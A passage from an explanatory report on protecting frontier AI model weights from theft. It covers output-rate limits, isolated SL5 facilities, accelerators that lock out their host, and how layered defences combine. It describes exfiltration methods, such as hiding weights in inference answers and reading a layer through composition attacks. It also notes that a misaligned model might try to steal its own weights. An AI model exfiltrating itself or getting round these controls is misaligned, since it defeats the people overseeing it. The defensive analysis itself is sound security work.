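| 1% of the model per year, an example for SL3 | 100 years | 3 years |
| 400 kilobytes per hour, RAND's example for a research server | 285 years | 9 years |
| 100 bits per second, Nevo's example | 2,500 years | 79 years |

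RAND anticipated this and advised developers to calculate their limits as if the model were at most a tenth of its actual size. A 5% limit would then allow 5 gigabytes a year, and a thief would need about six years to extract the reduced copy.

The limit also has to cover all copies of the model together. If a developer runs 100 sites with a separate 5% annual limit at each, a thief can use the same flaw to take a different part of the model from each site and have all of it in about ten weeks. Individual quotas can add up in the same way. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could have a gigabyte of output a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. A thief who controlled all 50 could remove 600 gigabytes a year, far more than RAND's own 1% limit would allow for a one-terabyte model.

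Even at 100 bits per second, an attacker could send out the weight-decryption key in less than three seconds, so the serving program shouldn't be able to read it. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to keep such keys in a separate secure component that the host can't access.

### Limits and a public service

RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about whether output limits are worth their cost, and both sides may be right about different systems.

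A public service sends out too much data for a strict limit on output to work. Nevo estimated in 2024 that ChatGPT sent out at least 100 billion bits a day. If the limit for a one-terabyte model were 5% of the model's size per year, a service that large would reach it in four days. If the developer set the limit just high enough for normal traffic, a thief who took over all of that traffic could copy out the whole model in 80 days.

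An internal system's output is easier to limit. A 500-word answer is roughly 24,000 bits, so a 5% limit on a one-terabyte model would allow about 45,000 such answers a day, which is plenty for a few hundred researchers. At 100 bits per second, though, the system could send only one answer every four minutes.

An output limit would require researchers to change how they work, but it is meant to give them more freedom than a rule allowing only approved code, which several complained about to Nevo's team. They could run whatever they liked on the weights, as long as the results were small. At 100 bits per second, a 500-kilobyte picture of a graph would take 11 hours to send, but 200 numbers from which to draw the same graph would take about half a minute. Nevo argued that people can't meaningfully take in more than 100 bits per second.

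His argument is weaker for a laboratory where AI agents do much of the research, because agents can read and write far faster than people. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping most of that traffic inside the enclave. The system could strip out the model's intermediate reasoning and combine results before sending them out. The strongest model could also send out only a broad experimental plan for weaker models to carry out. This slows the work somewhat, and the weaker models may carry out the plan badly.

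A public service could also check its answers for stolen weights. A thief who controls the inference code can hide them in answers to his own questions, where they may look like ordinary text. In November 2025 Roy Rinberg and colleagues proposed recomputing answers on a trusted machine and looking for differences that normal variation can't explain. On a model with 30 billion weights, they estimated that this would slow a thief by a factor of more than 200, so a theft that would have taken 80 days would take about 44 years. The developer has to pay for the extra computation and protect another machine that holds the weights.

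### Smaller programs

The most direct way to reduce the number of flaws is to run less code. RAND quotes security researcher Mark Dowd's advice that, against a persistent attacker, "the attack surface is the vulnerability". A developer should therefore remove code even if it has no known bugs.

The calculations for running a model don't need much code. In 2023 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a program of about 700 lines that runs Meta's Llama 2 models. A commercial service needs far more, because it has to combine many users' requests, divide the model among accelerators and handle images and video. Optional features add flaws of their own. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in a component that spreads a model over several machines. Leaving that component out would have removed the flaw.

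Developers can also move the riskiest code away from the weights. A separate machine could decode images, check requests and turn text into a list of numbers, then pass only simple, fixed-format data to the program that holds the weights. A customer who took over that machine through a malformed video could read other customers' requests, but he would need another flaw in a much smaller program to reach the weights. For SL4, RAND goes further and wants all connections to pass through specialised hardware that can't run arbitrary code and supports only a few simple requests.

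This approach slows development. RAND thinks that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict security review because they have so many dependencies, and that securing or replacing them would take a great deal of work. Engineers would also have to rewrite and audit part of the small program whenever a new model needed a calculation it didn't support. Pattern Labs and Anthropic are more optimistic, and think a well-designed loader could run a wide range of models without frequent changes. AI coding tools should make the rewriting much easier, though someone would still have to decide whether the result is safe.

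### Signed code only

Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators in a weight enclave to run only signed code. The manufacturer would sign the firmware, and the small programs that do individual calculations would have to pass tests before being signed. A thief who took over the host machine then couldn't simply load a program that copies the weights.

Signatures don't prevent all exploits. An attacker who corrupts a running program's memory can often make it execute pieces of its own signed code in a harmful order. Malicious code inserted before the developer signs the program also gets a valid signature. If the signed program is a Python interpreter, it may run an attacker's unsigned script unless the developer restricts what it accepts.

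Delays may be worse for researchers than the restrictions themselves. RAND's SL4 measures include a wait of at least 24 hours before anyone can change the code that handles the weights, so that several people have time to spot a malicious change. A researcher who normally tries ten versions of a program in a day would need at least ten days if each version depended on the results of the last. Many tools also generate new accelerator code while they run, to suit the exact size of a task. A developer would have to generate and sign all the versions in advance or accept slower code.

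Research that doesn't need the protected weights could avoid most of this delay. Thiergart and colleagues propose letting AI models run experiments in confined environments elsewhere on the network. The full delay would then fall mainly on people who train, serve or study the protected model.

### Fixed accelerator programs

Signed code is still open to composition attacks, in which a hostile host chooses the order of the calculations. A tiny model layer shows the principle. Suppose its weights are:

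| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Row 2 | 2 | 7 |

Multiplying these weights by the input (1, 0) gives (3, 2), the first column, and multiplying them by (0, 1) gives (5, 7), the second. Multiplication and returning a result to the host are both legitimate operations that every model needs. Normally the result of one layer goes straight to the next, and the host receives only the final answer. A hostile host that can request the result after a single multiplication can read the layer one column at a time.

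Testing every possible order is infeasible, because 200 approved operations can form about 10²³ different sequences of ten. Thiergart and colleagues would therefore restrict the order. Firmware could enforce approved sequences, as in the Ascend-CC research design, but chipmakers would have to add the feature. A developer can instead fuse many operations into one program and verify it without the chipmaker's help, but fusing them makes the developer's software more complicated.

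In May 2025, researchers at Stanford fused a whole Llama model with a billion weights into a single accelerator program that ran more than 1.5 times as fast as popular serving systems. They did it for speed and didn't check for leaks. Verifying a fused program for a frontier model would be a much bigger project, because the model is hundreds of times larger and runs on many accelerators.

Even inference code with every bug fixed may reveal information about the weights through its permitted answers. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20 by sending ordinary requests and analysing the detailed probabilities returned. OpenAI and Google then changed what their services returned. The final layer is a small part of a model, and nobody has shown that the method can recover the rest. Still, a verifier has to consider what many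 answers reveal together as well as individually.

Fixed programs suit inference best because a finished model repeats nearly the same calculation for every word. Training changes more often, and each new method might need a new program and another verification. Research into how a model works internally may be the hardest to do with a fixed program, because it often aims to read the intermediate values that the program is meant to keep inside the accelerator.

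## What trusted hardware adds inside an isolated, guarded facility

Most people on both sides accept that a developer facing a leading state needs a guarded building with no internet connection as well as a secure chip. But if the building keeps thieves out, the chip's protections might add little except expense. Two designs published in 2026 help to show how much those protections add, as does an experimental accelerator whose security doesn't depend on the server it sits in.

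### The building

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues specifies a network with no outside connections. The network can cover several sites, such as a research office in San Francisco and a data centre elsewhere. It contains smaller networks, called weight enclaves, for the machines that train, run, fine-tune or study the protected models. Each enclave stays inside one building and can't connect directly to another enclave. Data too large for an enclave's outgoing limit has to leave on encrypted physical media, such as a disk.

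Every machine on the wider network, including a researcher's terminal, has to be in a "red zone". The rules for these rooms come from ICD 705, the directive that governs rooms for America's most sensitive intelligence:

- Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier that also muffles sound. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them.
- Shielding blocks radio signals, and separate power equipment stops a spy from learning anything by monitoring the electricity supply.
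- Nobody may bring in a wireless device, a camera or a microphone.
- People enter through two interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind someone else.
- At least two people with the highest of five internal clearances must be present at all times. Everyone else, including repair staff, needs a constant escort.

Racks that process the protected models need their own shielding, which must reduce signal power by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion, over a wide range of frequencies. Any cable carrying enclave traffic out of the red zone must run through hardened, alarmed conduit. Intelligence facilities normally need such conduit only for unencrypted traffic, but Thiergart and colleagues require it for encrypted traffic too.

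The company's own security chief or site manager would certify the building. The draft lists as an open question whether this gives real assurance compared with government accreditation. A security chief who can delay a model's release by refusing to certify the building will be under a lot of pressure to certify it.

### Locking the host out of the accelerator

Thiergart and colleagues don't assume that the servers inside the building are safe, so they want each accelerator to protect itself from its host, the server that feeds it data and commands. The accelerator must cut off the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting anything, and must encrypt the results before restoring access. A host administrator can't override this. Accelerators must also verify one another's identity without relying on the host.

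The draft requires tamper protection wherever secrets are in plaintext. This might include erasing the secrets when the accelerator detects an intrusion, but the draft leaves the exact mechanisms to each organisation.

The design in NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* still relies on the main processor's TEE, but Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *Ascend-CC*, showed that the accelerator can manage without it. They modified an Ascend 910A, an AI accelerator made by Huawei, where most of them worked. Their system runs a model like this:

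1. The model's owner agrees on an encryption key with the accelerator. The host carries the messages but can't learn the key. The exchange relies on a secret that Huawei put into the chip during manufacturing and on a measurement of the firmware, so the owner can detect an imitation chip or outdated firmware.
2. The owner encrypts the weights and the small programs that perform the calculations. The owner also creates an authentication code that covers the programs in their correct order.
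3. The host copies the encrypted files into the accelerator's memory and queues the calculations.
4. When the host orders the model to run, the accelerator removes the host's access to that memory and to the queue.
5. The accelerator checks the queue against the approved programs and their order. If the host has added, removed or rearranged anything, the run stops.
6. The accelerator decrypts the weights, runs the model and encrypts the answer. Only then can the host collect it.

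The fifth step defends against composition attacks. The design also makes an interposer on the server's main memory much less useful, because the main processor never has the plaintext weights or their key.

Dhar and colleagues compared the protected accelerator with an unmodified one:

| Model | Task | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 125 million weights | Loading the model | 50–71% |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million weights | Processing 50 tokens | 16% |
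| GPT-Neo, 125 million weights | Processing about 2,000 tokens | 0.91% |
| A version of Llama 3, 8 billion weights | Processing about 2,000 tokens | 0.028% |

The percentage falls with larger models and longer prompts because they take much longer to process, while encrypting and decrypting the data takes only about 100 microseconds. Even the worst figure amounts to a short delay, since GPT-Neo normally loads in about a quarter of a second.

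These results are encouraging, but the largest model tested had only 13 billion weights. A single Ascend 910A doesn't have enough memory for a model with 70 billion. A frontier model would need many accelerators with encrypted links between them, which could add much more delay.

The security case is also incomplete. Dhar and colleagues offer an informal analysis, not a mathematical proof, and exclude side channels. They argue that physical access wouldn't help an attacker because all data entering or leaving the accelerator is encrypted. Encryption protects well against someone tapping the connection to the host, but the weights are in plaintext in the accelerator's memory while the model runs. Someone who could open the package and read that memory might still get them, so the SL5 draft adds tamper protection.

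The manufacturer's key is still the root of trust. An American laboratory is very unlikely to trust Huawei with that key, but Dhar and colleagues think their approach would also work on GPUs and Google's TPUs. On Huawei's Ascend chip, they needed only new firmware and software, because the chip already had secure key storage and memory access control. Another vendor whose chips have similar features might be able to add this protection without designing a new chip. Tamper protection would take longer, since it has to be part of the physical product.

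### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's August 2026 design for a secure inference data centre has a narrower purpose, which is to run models that are already trained. Its three main defences are strict partitions within the system, one-way links called data diodes, and formally verified rules for moving data between partitions.

A typical data diode has only a light transmitter at one end of an optical fibre and only a receiver at the other, so nothing can travel back, whatever software an attacker installs. This makes it much more dependable than a firewall, which a software flaw or a careless administrator can open.

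However, a model has to receive questions and send back answers. An operator could use one diode for questions and another for answers, but a thief who controlled the model's software could try to send the weights out with the answers. The partition at the exit therefore has to check what leaves. A simple circuit that forwards only short pieces of text is far easier to verify than a general-purpose server with an operating system. RAND recommends purpose-built components with as few features as possible, and formal methods for the parts that need the highest assurance.

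RAND's public summary of the design doesn't mention TEEs. It credits the partitions, diodes and verified protocols with protecting the weights, which somewhat supports the view that isolation can provide most of the protection. But the summary doesn't rule out TEEs inside the partitions, so it can't settle the question.

Under SL5 in RAND's 2024 report, developers could store weights either on a completely isolated network or in tamper-proof devices modelled on hardware security modules, which organisations such as certificate authorities use to guard their most valuable keys. These devices would hold the weights inside a TEE and allow only inference and limited fine-tuning.

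RAND expected developers to train models and do some research on the isolated network, but to use the special devices for every production service, including internal ones. Each RAND security level includes all the measures from the levels below, and SL4 calls for confidential computing when it is available. So RAND wanted trusted hardware as an extra layer on the isolated network and as the main defence elsewhere.

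### What the chip adds to a secure building

The two kinds of protection overlap against some threats but not others. The table assumes a building like the one in the SL5 draft and accelerators that lock out their hosts:

| Threat | What isolation and guards contribute | What the accelerator adds |
|---|---|---|
| Malware on a server | Very few ways to send data out | The malware finds only encrypted weights |
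| One dishonest administrator | A second person who may notice | Administrator rights don't give access to the weights |
| Theft of a disk holding the weights | Guards, escorts and searches | The host's staff never have the key |
| Two dishonest insiders with tools | Searches and inspections | Depends on the tamper protection |
| A flaw in the approved inference code | Very few ways to send data out | Almost nothing |
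| An implant in the accelerator | Very few ways to send data out | Almost nothing |
| Radio emissions | Shielding | Almost nothing |

Isolation and guards protect the weights more than the accelerator does, because they help against every threat in the table. The accelerator mainly helps against people and software already inside the facility.

That contribution is valuable because air gaps do fail. In 2021 Alexis Dorais-Joncas and Facundo Muñoz of the security company ESET reviewed 17 known sets of malware designed to attack isolated networks and found that all of them used USB drives to cross the gap. Some collected files and stored them until someone plugged in a drive that would carry them out. The SL5 draft forbids network connections but relies on physical media for large transfers, so an attacker could try something similar there. The malware might be able to copy plaintext weights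 from an ordinary server, but it would get only ciphertext if the accelerator alone could decrypt them.

Encryption also greatly increases the amount of data a thief must take. RAND's 2024 limit for an isolated network allows up to 50 gigabytes to leave each month, after several people have reviewed each transfer. A thief who can read a one-terabyte model might shrink it to a useful copy of about 31 gigabytes, which he could take out in under three weeks without exceeding the limit if he fooled the reviewers. If the model is encrypted, he can't shrink it by rounding off its numbers. Taking the whole encrypted file would require 20 months, and he would still need the key. He might be able to take only the parts he wanted if the file's layout revealed which ones they were, so the owner should hide the layout too.

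AI agents are another reason to distrust the host. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model might try to steal its own weights, although this version of the draft has no measures specifically against this. Guards would not stop an agent that already administers the servers, but an accelerator that locks out its host would also lock out the agent, unless the agent could change the approved code.

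The facility also makes several attacks on trusted hardware harder, because an attacker must get a forged attestation, an interposer or doctored firmware inside before using it. The chip's weaknesses are therefore much less dangerous here than in a rented server, although an implant already in the hardware when it is delivered avoids most of these obstacles.

### Why RAND asks for four layers, then eight

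RAND wants developers to maintain two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It defines a layer as independent if that layer should remain secure even after all the others have failed completely. Testers should attack each layer separately and count the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why independence matters so much. Suppose each of four layers stops 80% of attempts, so that 20% get through it. If the layers are independent, the share that gets through all four is:

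0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or 0.16%

Now suppose all four depend on the same root of trust, and there is a 10% chance that the thief can use it to defeat them all at once. In the other 90% of cases, the layers work independently as before:

0.1 + (0.9 × 0.0016) = 0.10144, or about 10.1%

The shared root makes theft more than 60 times as likely. Doubling the number of layers barely helps while they all share it:

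| Each layer stops | Four independent layers | Eight independent layers | Four layers, 10% shared risk | Eight layers, 10% shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of attempts | 0.16% | 0.0003% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| 50% of attempts | 6.25% | 0.39% | 15.6% | 10.4% |

The second row suggests why RAND asks for more layers at SL5. RAND expects the most capable states to find unknown software flaws and unexpected methods rapidly, which makes each layer less reliable. In this example, four layers that each stop half of all attempts let through more than 6%, while eight let through less than 0.4%. RAND gives no formula for choosing four and eight, so the numbers are best read as expert judgement about how much redundancy a developer needs.

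Against a state able to attack the chip vendor, trusted hardware's memory isolation, attestation, controlled key release and signed firmware are closer to one layer of defense than four. All of them may depend on that vendor's chip and keys, and a trojan in the chip could defeat them all.

Guards and procedures can share a weakness too. The escort, the second person in the room and the engineer who approves new code may all have passed the same background check. If a foreign intelligence service has learned how to get its agents through that check, it could place them in several of these roles, and adding a third person to the room would then help less than expected.

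Taken literally, RAND's definition excludes today's commercial TEEs. They rely on the building to keep out anyone who might tamper with the memory connection, so they may not stay secure if the guards fail. An accelerator with strong tamper protection would come much closer to meeting the definition. Guards also fit it poorly, because a remote thief never has to pass them. Counting the layers on each route to the weights is more practical. A developer might find five against a remote intruder but only two against a corrupt technician.

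### What isolation costs

The most obvious drawback is that the public can't use the model, because the SL5 network has no publicly accessible components. Thiergart and colleagues accept this because they expect the laboratory to use the protected model mainly for its own research. RAND likewise recommends its data centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

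Research would also be slower. Researchers now write and test code interactively all day, but they could not do so inside a weight enclave. All outside data, including training sets and software, would first go to a physically separate area, where automated systems would screen it for material designed to mislead or sabotage AI models. People would review at least some of what those systems flagged. Thiergart and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to detect such material reliably when the attacker is sophisticated, so the screening would delay research without fully protecting the laboratory.

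Training one model across several buildings might become impossible. The machines normally exchange updates after every step. At two bytes per weight, one full update for a model with a trillion weights is 2 terabytes, far too much for an enclave's outgoing connection. If a step takes 20 seconds, machines in one building can exchange updates 4,320 times a day, while machines in two enclaves that rely on a daily courier could do it once. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some reinforcement learning might work with daily exchanges, but they call the idea speculative. The alternative is to put all the accelerators for a training run in one building, which then needs an enormous supply of power.

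Maintenance would need more people. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions, most of them hardware problems, during 54 days of training Llama 3 on as many as 16,384 GPUs. That is nearly eight a day. If even a quarter required a technician, there would be about two escorted visits a day. RAND would also forbid staff from connecting outside equipment to diagnose a fault, even if the whole system were down.

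Money alone may not be enough to find trustworthy staff. The SL5 draft sets out background checks modelled on those for American security clearances, with interviews for people in the most sensitive jobs. But a private company can't search government intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues say developers may need help from the government, and perhaps new laws, to vet staff well enough to guard against state-level attackers.

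Locking the host out of the accelerator seems a small burden by comparison. If the overhead on a frontier model were anywhere near the 0.028% that Dhar and colleagues measured, researchers wouldn't notice it. The main burden comes earlier, when the developer has to persuade a chipmaker to add the features and then wait for them. A developer that has already paid for the building therefore has good reason to want the chip as well, even if the chip stops only a few of the attempts that get past the guards.

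### Models in ordinary and foreign data centres

A public service can't run entirely in an isolated building. Trusted hardware has to provide much more of the protection in data centres connected to the internet, and RAND wanted the special tamper-proof devices used there. In 2024 RAND knew of no existing version of these devices, and researchers were still proposing to develop one in 2026.

The forum post *Private AI Clouds Are the Future of Inference* calls decrypting weights only inside trusted hardware "an important step" towards SL5. It points out that a thief would then have to break the same protections that keep customers' questions private. This is safer than leaving the weights in ordinary memory, but a single flaw could expose both the weights and the questions, and a state may spend far more to steal a frontier model than anyone would spend to read a customer's messages.

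The security of the data centres themselves is unlikely to make up for confidential computing's weaknesses. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a paper from the AI policy institute IAPS that drew on 21 experts, concluded that the AI data centres now under construction are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. Following common security standards may not help much, because *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, found that they weren't designed for AI training. That paper looked at the relatively simple case of a data centre with one owner and one tenant, and warned that including other uses, such as inference, complicates the problem.

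Every extra copy also reduces the value of the isolated building. RAND warns that thieves can simply take a less secure copy, however well the developer guards the others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a thief has a 1% chance of success at the isolated facility and an independent 5% chance at each of ten ordinary data centres. The chance that at least one theft succeeds is:

1 − (0.99 × 0.95¹⁰) = 0.41, or 41%

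Even a perfect isolated facility would reduce this only to about 40%. The facility is therefore worth its cost only for weights that the developer doesn't also keep somewhere easier to steal from. The developer would have to keep its most dangerous model inside and sell access to a weaker one. Competition makes that difficult, because a rival that sells access to its best model can win the customers.

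Pressure to build data centers abroad makes the choice even harder. Brookings, in *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas*, points to limits on how much computing capacity the United States can build at home. If the host country's government is the thief, the building gives the weights almost no protection, and their security depends on whether the accelerator can withstand an attacker with unlimited time to examine it in a laboratory. Today's commercial accelerators are not guaranteed to withstand this, so a developer should send abroad only the weights that it could accept losing to the host state.
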